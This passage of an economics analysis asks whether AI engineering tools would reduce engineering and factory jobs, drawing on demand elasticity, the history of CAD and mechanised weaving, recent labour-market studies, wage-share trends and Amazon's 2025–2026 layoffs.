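One project now takes 1,000 engineer-years (100 × 10). With the tools, it would take 10 engineer-years (10 × 1). To keep the same number of engineers employed, companies would have to do 100 times as many projects. If the change took ten years, the number of projects would have to grow by about 58% every year.

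His jet engine example is less drastic. If a thousand people finished an engine in one year instead of ten, each engine would take a tenth of the work, and ten times as many projects would be enough to keep them all employed.

Economists describe how buyers respond to a lower price with the elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 2%. For large changes, a simple version is:

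new quantity = old quantity × (old price / new price)^e

where *e* is the elasticity. If the price of a project fell a hundredfold along with the engineering work, an elasticity of 1 would keep employment exactly level. With an elasticity of 0.5 there would be only ten times as many projects, and nine engineers in ten would lose their jobs. With 1.5 there would be a thousand times as many projects and ten times as many engineers.

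The price would not fall that far, however, because companies also pay for materials, prototypes, tests and machinery. If those costs stayed the same, demand would have to be far more elastic:

| Engineers' share of a project's cost today | Fall in the total cost | Elasticity needed to keep all the engineers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 2.1 |
| 50% | about 50% | 6.7 |
| 30% | about 30% | 13 |

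For a whole category of products, an elasticity above 3 would be unusual. The table is somewhat too pessimistic because it ignores speed. A company that can sell a product nine years sooner has a reason to start more projects even at the same cost. If AI also made testing and manufacturing cheaper, the elasticity needed would be closer to 1, so engineers' jobs depend partly on how much AI can shorten the rest of a programme.

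宇航猿 reports a version of the argument in which cutting the cost of invention to a tenth would create more than ten times as many opportunities. In other words, the elasticity would be above 1. That may be true, but more opportunities would not necessarily mean more jobs. If there were ten times as many projects and each needed a hundredth of the engineering work, they would employ a tenth of today's engineers.

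Bezos also said that 99.9% of people's ideas for products never leave their heads because they are too hard to carry out. Taken literally, that means people pursue one idea in a thousand, and a hundredfold increase would raise that to one in ten. So there may be enough ideas, but people also have to want the products. Airlines could not use a hundred times as many new jet engines. Demand is probably much more elastic for things nobody designs today because too few people would buy them, such as a valve made for a single factory.

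Hoffman expects cheaper tinkering to produce new goods as important as the bicycle in the 1890s or the desktop computer in the 1990s. She cites a PwC estimate that most of AI's contribution to growth by 2030 will come from people buying more rather than from higher productivity. That is a forecast, but it fits the past, when new industries often created jobs that nobody had predicted.

### What happened to drafters and weavers

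Computer-aided design (CAD) is the obvious precedent. Before CAD, engineers worked out a design and drafters drew it by hand. In the mid-1990s, when many offices had already switched to CAD, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 300,000 drafters and 1.3 million engineers. By 2023, its count of drafters had fallen by a third to about 200,000, while its count of engineers had risen by about 30% to 1.7 million, roughly in line with growth in total employment.

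CAD was not the only cause. American manufacturers also moved work abroad, and the bureau changed some of its job categories in between. But CAD made drawing much faster, and many engineers began to do it themselves. They still had to decide what to draw, which the software could not do.

An artificial general engineer is supposed to do much of that part as well. Engineers who set the requirements, check the results and take responsibility for the design might fare as engineers did when CAD was introduced, while those who mostly adjust shapes and set up simulations could fare as the drafters did.

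CAD also never cut the work on a project a hundredfold. The mechanisation of weaving came closer. The economist James Bessen has shown that machines automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, a fiftyfold reduction. American mills still employed about four times as many weavers in 1900 as in 1830. Because cloth had been expensive and many people owned very few clothes, demand grew faster than the work per yard shrank.

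This is good evidence that Bezos's argument can hold even for an enormous gain in productivity. It took most of a century, though, and the population grew about sixfold between 1830 and 1900. Some of the new mill jobs also replaced weaving that families had done at home. In the twentieth century, once people had plenty of clothes, further improvements to the machines reduced employment. Bessen found a similar rise and fall in steel and cars.

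### Factory workers

Manufacturing employs about 8% of American workers outside farming, Hoffman reports, and engineers are a small minority of them. For the rest, the calculation is different:

factory work = number of goods made × hours of work per item

A tool that only speeds up design does not change the hours of factory work needed to make each item. If it leads factories to make more products in much the same way as before, they will need more workers. But a better design can also reduce the labour needed per item, for instance by combining five parts into one. If output grew by half while the hours per item fell by 40%, factories would need 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times as much labour, a loss of one job in ten.

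Faber suggested to Bajaj that factories would not have workers because companies were already automating them. Bajaj agreed that much of the work was automated but still predicted more jobs. But American manufacturing employment fell from about 19.5 million in 1979 to under 13 million in 2025, even as output roughly doubled. Imports account for part of the decline. New factories would still need electricians, technicians and people to install the machines, but they might not be built in the towns that lost the old ones.

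### What AI has done to employment so far

Prometheus has not released a product, so nobody can measure its effect on engineers. Economists have studied other occupations, mainly those in which people use language models.

The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used records covering millions of workers from ADP, an American payroll company. After allowing for hiring or cuts that affected a whole company, it found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in jobs where AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service, relative to jobs where it can do few. Older workers in the same jobs were not affected in this way. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help them do the work.

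For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their time, but their earnings and hours did not change relative to other workers'. The data were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than about 1%. However, the data end in 2024, before AI coding agents came into wide use, and an average can hide losses among the youngest workers.

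In March 2026, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory published *Labor market impacts of AI*, which used a US government household survey and data on how people use Claude. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Young people were starting jobs in those occupations about 14% less often than before, though this result was barely statistically significant. Anthropic sells the technology being studied, but the finding about young workers does not favor the company.

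Some estimates for the whole economy are gloomier. Gioino (2026), in *'AI is going to create a labor shortage'*, reports that Goldman Sachs put the loss at roughly 16,000 American jobs a month, with young and entry-level workers hit hardest. That is about 190,000 a year, or 0.1% of all jobs, which is serious for the people who lose their jobs but small next to the millions of Americans who change jobs every month. Technology companies also laid off more than 115,000 people in the first five months of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

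So far AI has caused neither a general labour shortage nor mass unemployment. The results for young workers are the most relevant to engineering. If better tools let senior engineers do more, a company may hire fewer graduates. That would save money at first, but graduates learn to recognise bad designs by working on real designs, so the company would later be short of people who can check what the tools produce.

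Bezos has a point about radiologists, one of his examples. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, said medical schools should stop training them because computers would soon read scans better. But in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and faster reading seems to have led doctors to order more scans.

### Do the gains have to be shared?

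When Faber asked whether everyone would benefit, Bezos returned to the example of the plough and said the gains "can't help but be shared". He said penicillin helps everyone and the iPhone is not reserved for a few people.

This is largely right for consumers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and most of the benefit went to buyers. Competition would probably make Prometheus's customers pass on much of their savings too.

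But people need an income as well as cheap goods. Suppose an engineer loses an $80,000 job and finds another at $60,000, while all prices fall by 10%. The new salary buys what $66,700 bought before, so the engineer is about 17% worse off.

Wages can also lag behind output for a long time. The best-known example is Britain's early industrial age, the era of the steam engine, which Bezos often mentions. Economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12%. Most of the difference went to profits. Wages then caught up, growing faster than output between 1840 and 1900. Bezos is right about the steam engine over the full 120 years, but many people who worked during the first 60 died before the wage gains came.

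More recently, American workers' share of the income that businesses generate has also fallen, from above 60% in 2000 to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since the government began measuring it in 1947. Pay can still rise when the share falls. If output per worker grew by 50% while the share fell from 62% to 54%, average pay would grow by about 31%. Economists disagree about how much of the fall is due to technology rather than other causes, such as the growing dominance of a few very profitable companies.

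The gains also differ between workers, which the average doesn't show. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded in 2022 that automation explained between 50% and 70% of the changes in the American wage structure from 1980 to 2016, mostly by lowering the relative pay of people who did routine work. *Who Profits from Patents?* (2019), by Kline, Petkova and colleagues, compared companies whose applications for valuable patents were initially allowed with similar companies whose applications were initially rejected. Workers received about 30 cents of every extra dollar the patents brought in, and most of that share went to men and to people in the better-paid half of the company.

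Bezos described the American economy to CNBC as "a tale of two economies", in which some people do really well and others struggle to pay for rent and groceries. That gap remains even though both groups have had the iPhone for years. He proposes abolishing income tax for the lower-earning half of the population, who he said pay only 3% of the total. This would help people who are working but do little for engineers who had lost their jobs.

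### Amazon's job cuts

Amazon, where Bezos is executive chairman, has made the largest job cuts in its history. It announced about 14,000 cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026 (Dunn, Shalvey and Zahn, 2026, *Amazon to reduce workforce by 16,000, company says in email to staff*). Together, the cuts amount to nearly 10% of its corporate staff, but only about 2% of its 1.58 million employees, most of whom work in warehouses (ARY News, *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI*).

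In January Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of personnel, told staff that making broad cuts every few months was "not our plan" (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees to prioritize growth areas*, 2026). Two much smaller rounds followed. In October 2026 Amazon cut fewer than 1,000 office jobs, mainly in the division that runs its shopping site (Sinkewicz, *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*, 2026). On 1 December it confirmed cuts in teams including Kindle, books and human resources, which Reuters put at fewer than 1,000 and GeekWire at a few hundred (EconoTimes, *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent*, 2026).

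Accounts conflict on whether AI caused the layoffs. Bezos told Sorkin in May that they were "not because of AI", and Amazon also denied that AI was behind the December cuts (Grace L., 2026, *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*). Galetti had spoken of removing layers of management and bureaucracy. But Gioino lists Amazon among the companies that have cited AI as a reason for cuts, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Amazon has said it plans to replace corporate workers with generative AI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that he expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years.

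These statements may each be true of different jobs. Amazon hired heavily during the pandemic and has been reducing that workforce since 2022, so it would probably have cut many of these jobs anyway. It is also spending enormous sums on data centres, and a company can cut staff to help pay for AI before AI does any of their work. To tell these causes apart, an outsider would need to know what the 30,000 people did and who or what does that work now.

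The cuts show that higher productivity at a growing company doesn't guarantee jobs there. Amazon's cloud business is growing fast, yet the company was still cutting office staff in December. The cuts don't refute Bezos's argument, which is about the whole economy over many years. Mills, for example, laid off hand weavers while weaving as a whole was growing. But the cuts don't support his argument either, since a company that expected workers to become scarce would have some reason to keep the ones it had.
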